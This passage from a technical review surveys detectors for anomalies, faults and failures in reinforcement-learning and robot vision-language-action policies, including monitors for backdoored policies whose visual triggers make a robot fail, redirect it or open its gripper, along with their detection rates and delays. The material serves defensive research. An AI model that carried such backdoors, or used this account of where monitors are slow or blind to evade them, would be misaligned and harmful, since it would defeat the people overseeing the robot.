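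### Later detectors for backdoored policies

Yu and colleagues later used the policy's action probabilities instead of its activations. They measure how many standard deviations each probability is from its clean average, then sum the squares to get an anomaly score. After five high anomaly scores in a row, their system starts replacing some of the policy's actions with actions recorded in normal play. In Breakout, this raised the average game score under attack from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the same policy without an attack. But a rule that waits for five steps would often be too slow in LavaWorld, where the trigger is in view for about three steps.

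*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores each step from the observations and actions so far, using a statistical model of normal play that becomes less certain when a sequence is unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.87 on three Atari games and 0.77 to 0.90 on four two-player games. Against a newer attack on two of the Atari games, it caught 75% to 80% of the affected steps, but its false alarm rate of about 10% per step would interrupt most normal episodes.

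The closest successors to the LavaWorld detector monitor robot policies. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs) with backdoors that a small visual trigger activates. Compressing the camera images or adding random noise to them left the attacks 100% successful, so generic input cleaning failed here as well. The paper's method converts each token's hidden state into an uncertainty estimate. When the trigger is present, these estimates become unusually uniform across the image. The method then looks for a small patch that returns the estimates to normal when masked, and paints over it. For one attack, BadVLA, this reduced the average success rate from 100% to 7%.

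*TMT* (2026) provides the timing data that the LavaWorld experiment lacks. One part of its detector learns what the tokens entering the policy's main network normally look like, and the other learns how they normally change from layer to layer. *TMT* fits the detector on clean rollouts from three simulated tasks and tests it on seven others, against three attacks. BadVLA makes the robot fail its task, GoBA redirects it to a goal of the attacker's choice, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. The table gives false alarm rates per clean rollout. The delay is the average number of policy queries between the trigger's appearance and the first alarm after it, among rollouts that had such an alarm.

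| Attack | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TMT: delay | Fu and colleagues: detected | Fu and colleagues: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83% | 8.6% | 0.3 | 18% | 51% |
| DropVLA | 74% | 0% | 5.7 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The method of Fu and colleagues works on BadVLA, one of the attacks they designed it for, and fails on the other two. Different backdoors evidently leave different traces in the activations, so generalising from the single trigger in LavaWorld is risky. The delay before the alarm also depends on the attack. For DropVLA, it averages 5.7 queries, which is probably long enough for the gripper to open first.

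*TMT* also has an advantage over the LavaWorld detector because it chooses which pair of layers to monitor after flagging and confirming a first backdoor incident on a familiar task. A user who needs protection from the first incident onwards can't rely on these figures.

In a test of GoBA attacks on a real robot arm, *TMT* detected every attack on two unfamiliar tasks and raised no false alarms. A detector that used only the robot's measured state, and no activations, got the same result. In simulation, that detector had caught fewer than 1% of the GoBA attacks on unfamiliar tasks and raised false alarms on 37% of the clean rollouts.

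## Control tasks where the disturbance shows only over time

The cross of lava in the grid world is visible as soon as it forms, but a worn motor may never produce an unusual observation. If a robot's joint delivers 80% of the force that the policy commands, each position and speed it passes through can be one that also occurred in training, with only the sequence of states being different.

Disturbances that show only over time limit detectors that read activations as much as detectors that read observations. A policy without memory computes its activations from the current observation alone, so a normal observation produces normal activations. MDX, which measures distance in the last hidden layer of Atari policies, would detect nothing until the fault had pushed the robot into an unusual state. A detector for such faults has to combine information from several steps, or read the activations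 of a policy that does.

### Normal readings in an abnormal order

Suppose a sensor's errors have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and each error is independent of the last. After a fault, each error depends on the one before it:

Yₜ = 0.95 Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where the fresh noise εₜ is small enough to keep the variance at 1. A single reading has the same distribution before and after the fault, so any score computed from one reading has an AUROC of 0.5. Two readings in a row reveal the fault, because the variance of the difference between consecutive errors falls from 2 to 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1. If each error depends instead on the one two steps earlier, consecutive errors are still independent, and even pairs of readings look normal. A detector then needs at least three.

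Nasvytis and colleagues built test environments around these two patterns. They trained policies with uncorrelated noise. At a random moment in each test episode, they made the noise correlated without changing its magnitude. In one environment the agent observed only noise. In others they added the noise to the observations or to the physical state of three standard control tasks: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and Reacher (moving a two-joint arm to a target).

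Their detector, DEXTER, reads the last ten observations. For each dimension of the observation, it computes hundreds of statistics, such as peaks, medians and autocorrelations. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by how few random splits separate them from normal examples, and DEXTER averages the scores over the dimensions. The main comparison was PEDM, which Haider and colleagues published in 2023. PEDM trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, samples predictions from them and uses the smallest prediction error as its score. Two changepoint detectors from statistics use observations, as DEXTER does, and none of the four methods uses the policy's activations.

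When the agent observed only noise, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation, against 0.89 and 0.83 for DEXTER. PEDM's failure is unsurprising because it was trained on uncorrelated noise, in which the current reading doesn't help predict the next one. It would therefore learn to ignore the current reading, and its score would depend only on the next reading, which looks normal by itself.

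With noise on the observations, DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 settings. The Reacher results fit the argument about pairs most closely. PEDM's AUROC there was 0.81 to 0.87 when the noise was correlated from one step to the next, but 0.50 to 0.51 when it was correlated only at every second step.

For alarm times, Nasvytis and colleagues added up the scores with a method called CUSUM. The running sum is

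Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā),

where Aₜ is the current score and Ā the average score in normal runs. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold. With noise on the observations, this version of DEXTER took 8 to 43 steps on average in Cartpole and Acrobot, and 12 to 197 in Reacher. An episode without an alarm counted as about 200 steps. With one-step correlated noise on Reacher's physical state, the average was 194 to 199 steps, so the detector missed most of these faults.

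PEDM did better than DEXTER on large, abrupt faults. When Nasvytis and colleagues severely distorted the actions or the physics in Cartpole, PEDM with CUSUM raised the alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER took 50 or more. But when they applied a strong external force in Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average detection time of 201 steps, which means it almost never raised an alarm. Its scores ranked the anomalous steps correctly but rarely reached the threshold.

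The target false alarm rate was 1% of normal episodes. The paper does not report the rate that the detectors achieved, but the published procedure would probably exceed the target. The procedure sets the threshold using a plain running sum, which can go below zero, but in operation the detectors use a sum that resets to zero whenever it would go negative. If three scores differ from the average by −3, +2 and +2, the plain sum peaks at 1 and the resetting sum at 4. The resetting sum is never lower than the plain one, so a threshold based on the plain sum is too low.

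DEXTER is also slow. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics per dimension with two: the window's average, and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. It reports about 600 times less computation and an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points over strong baselines. The noise example shows why two statistics can be enough. In a window of ten readings, one-step correlation raises the variance of the average from 0.1 to 0.85. It also lowers the expected sum of squared differences between the latest reading and the other nine from 18 to about 4.

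### When normal runs look anomalous

A detector's score can rise during an episode for reasons unrelated to any fault, such as a lander getting close to the ground. If researchers compare the steps after a fault with those before it, they count this drift as detection.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on fault-free runs of LunarLander, a simulated landing task. They labelled everything after the first third as anomalous and computed the AUROC, which should have been about 0.5 because there was no fault to detect. A detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge reached 0.81, and five others, including PEDM, reached 0.64 to 0.68.

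To correct for this, they compare each step after a fault with the same time step of a fault-free run from the same random seed. With this comparison, the trajectory-divergence detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, and PEDM's fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Nasvytis and colleagues had compared later steps with earlier ones, so drift may have affected their figures too.

All eight detectors use states, actions or transitions. The benchmark's Mahalanobis detector uses the same formula as MDX but applies it to the lander's states instead of hidden-layer activations.

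The table shows the five of the benchmark's nine faults that act mainly through time or dynamics. A stuck actuator often repeats an old engine command while the log records the new one. Scaled dynamics multiply every change of state by a constant, and gradual drift phases in the same scaling over 200 steps. Delayed observations are up to ten steps old. In the last row, the scaling applies only when the main engine fires. The delay is the average number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, counting a run with no alarm as 334 steps. The false alarm rate is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous steps.

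| Fault | Highest AUROC | Its delay | Its false alarms per step | Fastest detector | Its delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck actuator | Density, 0.92 | 45 | 51% | Mahalanobis, 0.89 | 32 |
| Scaled dynamics | PEDM, 0.93 | 297 | 17% | Time-series features, 0.90 | 27 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM, 0.87 | 326 | 49% | Time-series features, 0.80 | 81 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM, 0.70 | 323 | 85% | Time-series features, 0.53 | 73 |
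| Scaling for one action | PEDM, 0.64 | 334 | 88% | CUSUM, 0.47 | 146 |

Although a stuck actuator changes the dynamics, the best detector for it was surprisingly a density detector, which scores how rare a state is in normal runs. The wrong engine commands push the lander into states it doesn't normally visit, and after 45 steps on average, a single state can reveal the fault.

PEDM had the best AUROC on the other four faults but raised its alarms almost at the end of the run, if at all. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold to the highest score in normal validation runs, which keeps false alarms rare but delays the detection of real faults. In the last two rows, the fastest detectors have AUROCs near or below 0.5, so most of their early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault had started.

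PEDM also detected severe disturbances better than mild ones. Its AUROC was 0.61 when each movement was 15% larger than normal, and 0.93 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size.

The benchmark applies five of its nine faults, including delayed observations, to the recorded observations after the run has ended. The policy acts on the correct observations, so its activations during the run are normal. To test a detector that reads activations on these faults, one would have to feed the faulty observations to the policy while it acts.

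### Scoring transitions

The same group later extended the comparison to fifteen detectors, six tasks and ten separately trained policies per task in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They again compared matching time steps, and they chose the severity of each fault before running any detector.

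The table shows AUROCs from seven settings in which the fault is hard to see in a single observation. The Mahalanobis and density detectors score one state at a time, DEXTER uses a window of states, and forward error and PEDM use transitions. Forward error is a single network's error in predicting the next state from the current state and action.

| Task and fault | Mahalanobis | Density | DEXTER | Forward error | PEDM |
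|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, scaled dynamics | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| LunarLander, delayed observations | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Acrobot, scaled dynamics | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Acrobot, gradual drift | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Acrobot, weaker response to some actions | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
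| Breakout, delayed observations | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Single states give almost no information in these settings. Using transitions improves detection a great deal in Acrobot, somewhat in LunarLander, and hardly at all with delayed observations in Breakout. Sometimes the transition-based detector does worse. With scaled dynamics in Breakout, for example, PEDM reached 0.73 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.84.

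The remaining baselines also use nothing from inside the policy. An autoencoder and a CUSUM detector use states, two detectors use windows of states, and one measures how much several networks' predictions of the next state differ. In Breakout, a fixed random projection turns the image observations into 128 numbers for every detector. The results from fifteen detectors on sixty policies therefore provide no evidence about the policies' own features.

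The new detector in this comparison, ACTI, uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next one. The raw score is the difference between the log-likelihoods they assign to the observed transition. ACTI measures how far this score is from its normal value at the same time step, in either direction, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

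On the four faults that all six tasks shared (sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator), ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.827 for the Mahalanobis detector. Removing the backward network and keeping only the forward one left the AUROC about the same and made alarms come two steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues recommend this forward-only version. The gains came from simpler choices. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but also lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Comparing each score with the normal value for its time step shortened the delay by 16 steps.

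Across all severities, the average delay was 11 steps for ACTI, 12 for forward error, 13 for PEDM, 46 for DEXTER and 53 for the Mahalanobis detector. The thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, and a detector that fired at random at that rate would have an average delay of only 19 steps. A normal run of 1,000 steps would contain about 50 false-alarm steps, so most runs would probably stop at least once.

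The results for DEXTER with CUSUM suggest that fewer interruptions come with slower detection. This version was the only detector whose threshold came from the highest value in each whole normal episode, and its average delay was 132 steps, almost three times that of plain DEXTER.

The comparison also leaves out many of the hardest cases. Mittag and colleagues dropped any pairing of task and fault whose severity they could not properly control. This removed delayed observations and action-dependent dynamics, two of the most purely temporal faults, from four of the six tasks.

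### A guarantee that permits constant alarms

Transition scores can also come with a statistical guarantee. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) trains five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state from the current one. The threshold is the δ-quantile of the reconstruction errors recorded in the training environment, for a chosen δ. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors for a new transition are at or above this threshold. It uses only states, not policy features.

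The paper states that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, whereas the conformal calibration described earlier limits false alarms. But all the calibration data come from the training environment, which contains no faults, and errors from normal transitions cannot by themselves determine how large the errors from faulty transitions will be.

The guarantee follows for a single autoencoder if we assume that faulty transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors, so the detector flags about 95% of normal transitions and at least that share of faulty ones. For any δ, the guaranteed detection rate equals the false alarm rate, which is what a detector that fired at random would achieve.

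Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, they use five autoencoders and raise an alarm only when all five errors exceed the threshold. This also makes detections rarer, so the argument that guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ for a single autoencoder no longer applies. If the five errors were independent, the guaranteed rate would fall from 95% to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

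The score itself may still be useful. Its AUROC for changed physics and disturbed actions was 0.73 to 0.81 across four simulated tasks, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. The paper does not report false alarm rates at a fixed threshold or detection delays. It notes that predicting two steps ahead makes detection more accurate but slower, which fits the example of noise that is correlated only at every second step.

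### Comparing memory with the new observation

All of these detectors need a separate model of normal behaviour, but some agents already contain one. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and then trains its policy on runs simulated by that model. The policy takes the world model's internal state as input, so a score computed from that state counts as an internal-feature score here.

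The internal state has two parts. The first, *h*ₜ, is a recurrent memory vector that the network computes from the previous internal state and the last action. The second, *z*ₜ, is a compact description of the current situation. The world model predicts *z*ₜ from memory alone before the new image *x*ₜ arrives, then makes a better estimate from the memory and the image together. If the environment behaves as it did in training, the prediction and the later estimate should be close.

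Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) log (P(z) / Q(z)).

It is zero if P and Q are identical, and it becomes large when Q gives a low probability to something that P considers likely. The detector also makes two estimates with the memory replaced by a blank state *h*₀, one with the image and one without. It regards the observation as normal if

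KL[p(z|hₜ,xₜ) ‖ p(z|hₜ)] ≤ KL[p(z|hₜ,xₜ) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|hₜ,xₜ) ‖ p(z|h₀,xₜ)].

The left side is the surprise, which is how far the new image moved the estimate from the prediction. The right side is the improvement the image brings without memory, which is how much closer the image-only estimate is to the full estimate than a guess based on nothing is. The alarm goes off when the surprise exceeds this improvement.

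One test environment is a small maze in which a door fails to open even though the agent has the right key. The following numbers, invented to show the calculation, are the world model's probabilities that the door is open after the agent has used the key.

| Estimate based on | Door works | Door is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and image | 90% | 10% |
| Memory alone | 80% | 80% |
| Image alone | 85% | 15% |
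| Neither | 50% | 50% |

The right side is 0.37 − 0.01 = 0.36 whether or not the door works. If the door works, the surprise is 0.04, so there is no alarm. If the door is broken, the surprise is 1.15 because memory predicted an open door and the image shows a closed one, so the alarm goes off.

The right side can also be negative, if the image-only estimate is further from the full estimate than the guess based on nothing is. The inequality then fails whatever the surprise is, because a KL divergence is never negative.

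The world model recomputes the right side of the inequality at every step, so nobody has to tune a threshold in advance, which would require some idea of the faults to come. The inequality is still a rule of thumb. The formal argument for it assumes that memory already predicts the situation perfectly and that the world model is exactly right. Early in training, when neither is true, the detector flags everything as novel. Because the rule is fixed, an operator who wants fewer false alarms also has nothing to adjust.

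### How early the world model noticed

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on small mazes, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 300 episodes per novelty. The false alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. This is probably a share of steps rather than episodes, but they do not say.

Zollicoffer and colleagues mainly compared their method with RIQN, a group of recurrent networks that predict future observations without using the policy's internal state. RIQN's false alarm rate averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks, even though they had tuned its settings for each environment. They also tried comparing two images that the world model reconstructs, one from memory alone and one from memory and the new observation. This worked less well overall and needed a tuned threshold.

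In nine of the twelve Atari tests, the average detection delay was less than one step after the novelty first became observable. Most of these changes, such as cars turning invisible or freezing, were easy to see. Changed gravity in Seaquest took 46 steps to detect, although the AUROC was 0.95.

The control tasks include changes that resemble wear. Damping determines how strongly a joint resists movement, and friction determines how well the body grips the ground. The table gives the average delay in steps, followed by the AUROC.

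| Body and change | World-model test | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, low damping | 20 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.54 |
| Cartpole, high damping | 25 / 0.77 | 2 / 0.52 |
| Quadruped, low damping | 90 / 0.51 | 94 / 0.43 |
| Quadruped, high damping | 113 / 0.51 | 103 / 0.49 |
| Humanoid, low friction | 60 / 0.75 | 53 / 0.55 |
| Humanoid, high friction | 19 / 0.85 | 13 / 0.48 |
| Walker, low friction | 17 / 0.96 | 11 / 0.70 |
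| Walker, high friction | 6 / 0.99 | 14 / 0.72 |

RIQN's short delays in Cartpole mean little, because its false alarm rate there reached 68% and its AUROC is close to chance. The world-model test distinguishes changed physics from normal physics better than RIQN in every row, but it is at chance for the quadruped, and it takes much longer to detect these changes than visible ones.

The way the memory works may explain this. At every step, the world model updates its memory with what actually happened, so the next prediction starts from the real situation. A joint that moves slightly too slowly therefore produces a small surprise at each step rather than a growing one, and the published test doesn't sum these surprises. Adding up the excess surprise over time, as CUSUM does, might help detect slow changes, but it would require tuning a threshold.

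The world model also flags things that are new to it but harmless. In one maze, an agent that had always walked through a door from left to right had never seen the door's other side. When Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal to test the detector, it mostly reacted to the unfamiliar view of the door, and its accuracy was 49%. After they trained the agent from both sides of the maze, accuracy rose to 91%. The policy determines the observations the world model is trained on, so a more specialised policy leaves more of the environment novel to the model.

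The results don't depend entirely on DreamerV2. A version for a transformer-based world model kept false alarms at or below 1% in the Atari game Freeway. It took 3 to 13 steps to detect the disturbance, whereas the DreamerV2 version did so almost immediately.

### Recurrent policies without a world model

Many recurrent policies have a memory but no world model to compare it with. In principle, the memory could still be a good place to look for faults that develop over time. Take the simplest possible memory, a running average of the noisy readings from the earlier example:

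hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + 0.1 Yₜ.

With independent errors, *h*ₜ has a standard deviation of 0.23. With one-step correlation, this rises to 0.82 because successive errors tend to have the same sign and so cancel less. A detector that scores a single value of *h*ₜ by its distance from zero has an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a single reading. For the two-step pattern, which can't be detected even from pairs of readings, the AUROC is about 0.78. A single value of *h*ₜ can reveal these patterns because it retains information about earlier errors. MIND, a monitor built on named internal features, keeps running averages outside the policy.

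A trained policy's memory does not necessarily behave like this. A world model is trained to predict what comes next, so its memory has to track the dynamics. A policy trained only on task rewards retains what helps it get those rewards. If it trained on a single robot with constant friction, it did not need to estimate friction to do well, just as the CoinRun policy did not need to represent the coin. A policy trained with many levels of friction might well estimate it, since the best action would depend on it, but a new level within that range would not be novel.

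Published tests of this idea appear to be very rare. None of the benchmarks above includes a detector that reads a recurrent policy's own memory. Sedlmeier and colleagues compute their entropy score from the policy's output, not its memory, and classify states one at a time. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the entropy of DreamerV2's policy was only weakly related to the world model's surprise throughout training. A change can therefore affect the internal state without making the policy less decisive.

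It is therefore unknown how often and how quickly a policy's memory reacts to a worn actuator or correlated noise, and how many false alarms a useful threshold would cause. The memory is a function of past observations and actions, so it can't contain information that a full record of them lacks. Its possible advantages are that it is compact, is already computed, and may emphasise what matters for the policy's decisions. A fair test would have to compare it with a summary of recent observations that takes little compute, such as the two statistics in DEEDEE. The test would also have to compare memory values from the same time step in different episodes, because a recurrent memory is usually reset at the start of each episode and then accumulates information, so its values drift even when nothing is wrong.

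## SAFE, a failure probe trained on a robot model's hidden states

Most of the detectors described so far measure how unusual a situation is. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, June 2025) instead trains a probe on a VLA's hidden states, from both successful and failed rollouts, to score how likely the current rollout is to fail. A single probe covers many tasks and should also work on tasks without any collected rollouts.

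### Detecting failures from successes alone

SAFE is partly a response to FAIL-Detect, a method that needs no examples of failure. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that robots fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. Even on the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg, one of their policies failed in several ways across rollouts. It dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up. Robots that learn from demonstrations train almost entirely on successes, so Xu and colleagues treat failure as a form of novelty.

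FAIL-Detect fits a score to successful demonstrations and sets its threshold from further successful rollouts. It reads the robot's measured state and the output of the policy's own image encoder, so it is partly an internal-feature detector. Its best score, logpZO, comes from a network *f* that learns to turn observations *O* into random noise *Z*. For a new observation, the network makes a one-step estimate of the noise, and the score is the squared length of that estimate:

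Z_O = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Z_O‖².

The score is easier to understand as a prediction error, which stays small near the network's training data and grows elsewhere. Xu and colleagues expect a familiar observation to give an estimate that looks like a random draw from a bell curve. But if training pairs observations with noise at random, as their formula suggests, the best one-step estimate is the average noise, which is zero.

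With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts that raised no alarm. In one simulated task, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step, while Agia's comparison of successive plans, which samples 256 plans at each step, took 1.45 seconds.

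In the real-robot tests, some scores with thresholds set on familiar rollouts flagged almost every successful rollout when the starting conditions changed. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and placed an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill when it had trained with white and grey ones. One of the policies still cleaned up the spill with the green towel in 76% of 50 rollouts. Xu and colleagues say that successes in the new conditions were often slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds set on successes from the new conditions worked better, but an operator can set them only after noticing the change and collecting successful rollouts there.

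Gu and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for VLAs because they are meant to follow unfamiliar instructions. They cite success rates of 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on unfamiliar ones. A detector that treated every unfamiliar task as a failure would interrupt all the successful attempts at those tasks. Agia's encoder-based detector did this when it flagged every rollout with unfamiliar boxes.

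### The shared failure region

SAFE's design is based on a plot of hidden states. Gu and colleagues recorded the states from π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs actions as a series of tokens, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. They plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring vectors close together. Points from failing rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region, which they call the "failure zone", while points from successful rollouts stayed outside it throughout. In one rollout, the points were outside the zone while the robot carried a pot and moved into the zone after it dropped the pot.

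t-SNE had no information about which rollouts failed, so the separation in the plot did not come from the labels. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters, but clusters in a plot don't guarantee well-separated clusters in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any well-clustered plot could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters, and that a plot can hide how extreme an outlier is. A t-SNE plot can therefore suggest that failing rollouts share a region, but it can't establish how far that region lies from normal operation or whether a threshold could separate the two.

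A t-SNE plot can also lack visible clusters when the data has strong ones, as *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) shows with examples. This may have happened with SAFE. On a real robot arm, successes and failures overlapped in the plot, yet the trained probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on tasks it had trained on.

Even if the region is real, it may reflect similar camera images rather than failure itself. Gu and colleagues report that when π0-FAST fails in LIBERO, its actions usually become unstable and the arm swings into odd positions outside the camera's view. Hidden states from different tasks may then be similar because the images are similar. That would still be useful for detection, but it is a narrower finding than their conclusion that VLAs have "high-level knowledge about task success and failure". OpenVLA, another VLA, usually fails by freezing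 or shaking in place, and its failures form many small clusters instead of one region.

Time could also contribute, because LIBERO stops a rollout when the robot succeeds but lets failed rollouts continue to the time limit. The latest steps therefore come only from failures, so a region of hidden states from late steps would look like a region of failure.

### From hidden states to a score

SAFE reads the hidden states in the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into actions. At each query, the policy produces several vectors, one for each token it generates or, in π0, one for each future action at each round of refinement. SAFE reduces these to a single vector *e*ₜ, for example by averaging them or taking the last one. Gu and colleagues chose the method that worked best on validation rollouts.

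One version of the probe, SAFE-MLP, is a two-layer network *g* that scores each step by itself and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

The function σ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1, so the score can only rise, by less than 1 per query. Each rollout *i* has a single label *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded. Training minimises

L = Σᵢ [ yᵢ Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − yᵢ) Σₜ sₜ ],

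which pushes the score towards its maximum *t* in failed rollouts and towards zero in successful ones. Extra weights compensate for unequal numbers of successes and failures.

The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a small recurrent network, so its score can depend on the order of events and can fall again:

sₜ = σ(LSTM(e₁, …, eₜ)).

It trains with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, −Σᵢ Σₜ [yᵢ log sₜ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sₜ)]. Each probe trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond per query. By comparison, sampling ten plans instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

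Labelling whole rollouts takes little work because nobody has to mark when each failure began, but it also labels every normal step before a failure as "failed". *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) criticises SAFE for this and proposes a detector that uses the same rollout labels to learn which steps contain the failure.

SAFE-MLP's loss makes the problem worse. Each score includes the outputs from all steps so far, so in a rollout of 50 queries the loss counts the first output 50 times and the last only once. Training puts most weight on the early steps, when a rollout often still looks normal even if it will later fail. The probe can reduce its loss on these steps by learning which tasks or starting positions tend to end in failure. This may help it predict failures early, but it is different from detecting that something has gone wrong.

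### A threshold that follows the task

An accumulating score rises even in a successful rollout, so SAFE compares it with a threshold that changes over time. It sets this threshold with functional conformal prediction, which *The Importance of Being a Band* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) developed for data in the form of curves. SAFE uses the version from FAIL-Detect, which needs only successful rollouts and splits them into two groups.

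The first group provides the average score μₜ at each step and a spread *r*ₜ, the largest distance from the average at that step once the most extreme rollouts have been left out. For each rollout *j* in the second group, the method records the largest scaled rise above the average,

Dⱼ = maxₜ (sₜʲ − μₜ) / rₜ.

It then picks a multiplier *c* high enough that only a share α of these values should exceed it, and sets the threshold at

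δₜ = μₜ + c·rₜ.

The false alarm guarantee follows from the same argument about ranks as for a constant threshold, because each rollout still contributes only one number. (The appendix to FAIL-Detect prints the difference as the average minus the score. This is presumably a misprint, since it would measure how far scores fall below the average.)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the second group has 19 rollouts and the target is 5%. Then *c* is the largest of the 19 values, here 1.5. During the rollout in the table, an object slips out of the gripper after the fourth query.

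| Query | Average μₜ | Spread rₜ | Threshold δₜ | New output | Score sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth query, when the score of 1.80 exceeds the threshold of 1.40. A rollout that scored 0.90 at the second query would have triggered the alarm then, although a constant threshold of 1.40 would not have triggered it.

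Accumulation can also delay an alarm. If a rollout has gone well for a long time and its accumulated score is 5 below the threshold when the object slips, the alarm takes at least six more queries to trigger, however high the probe's outputs are.

### Results on tasks the probe had not trained on

Gu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts per task. The policies succeeded in 54%, 60% and 85% of rollouts, respectively. In each repetition, they held out three of the ten tasks from the probe's training. They also tested a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots. Each robot had four tasks, one of them held out, with 100 rollouts per task.

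In the real-world test, π0-FAST controlled a Franka arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and placing a lid on a pot. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task, 780 rollouts in total, and held out three tasks at a time. A later presentation of *SAFE* adds OpenVLA on a second type of arm, and the *SAFE* code includes rollouts from both arms.

The table shows AUROCs. The simulation columns average the four simulated benchmarks, except for token probability, which applies only to OpenVLA and π0-FAST because π0 does not generate tokens. "Seen" refers to new rollouts of tasks the detector was trained on.

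| Detector | Simulation, seen | Simulation, held out | Franka, seen | Franka, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
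| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Token probability flags rollouts in which the policy gave one of its own output tokens a low probability. It was the best of four such measures on held-out simulated tasks but still did poorly, as did the entropy scores of the game-playing policies.

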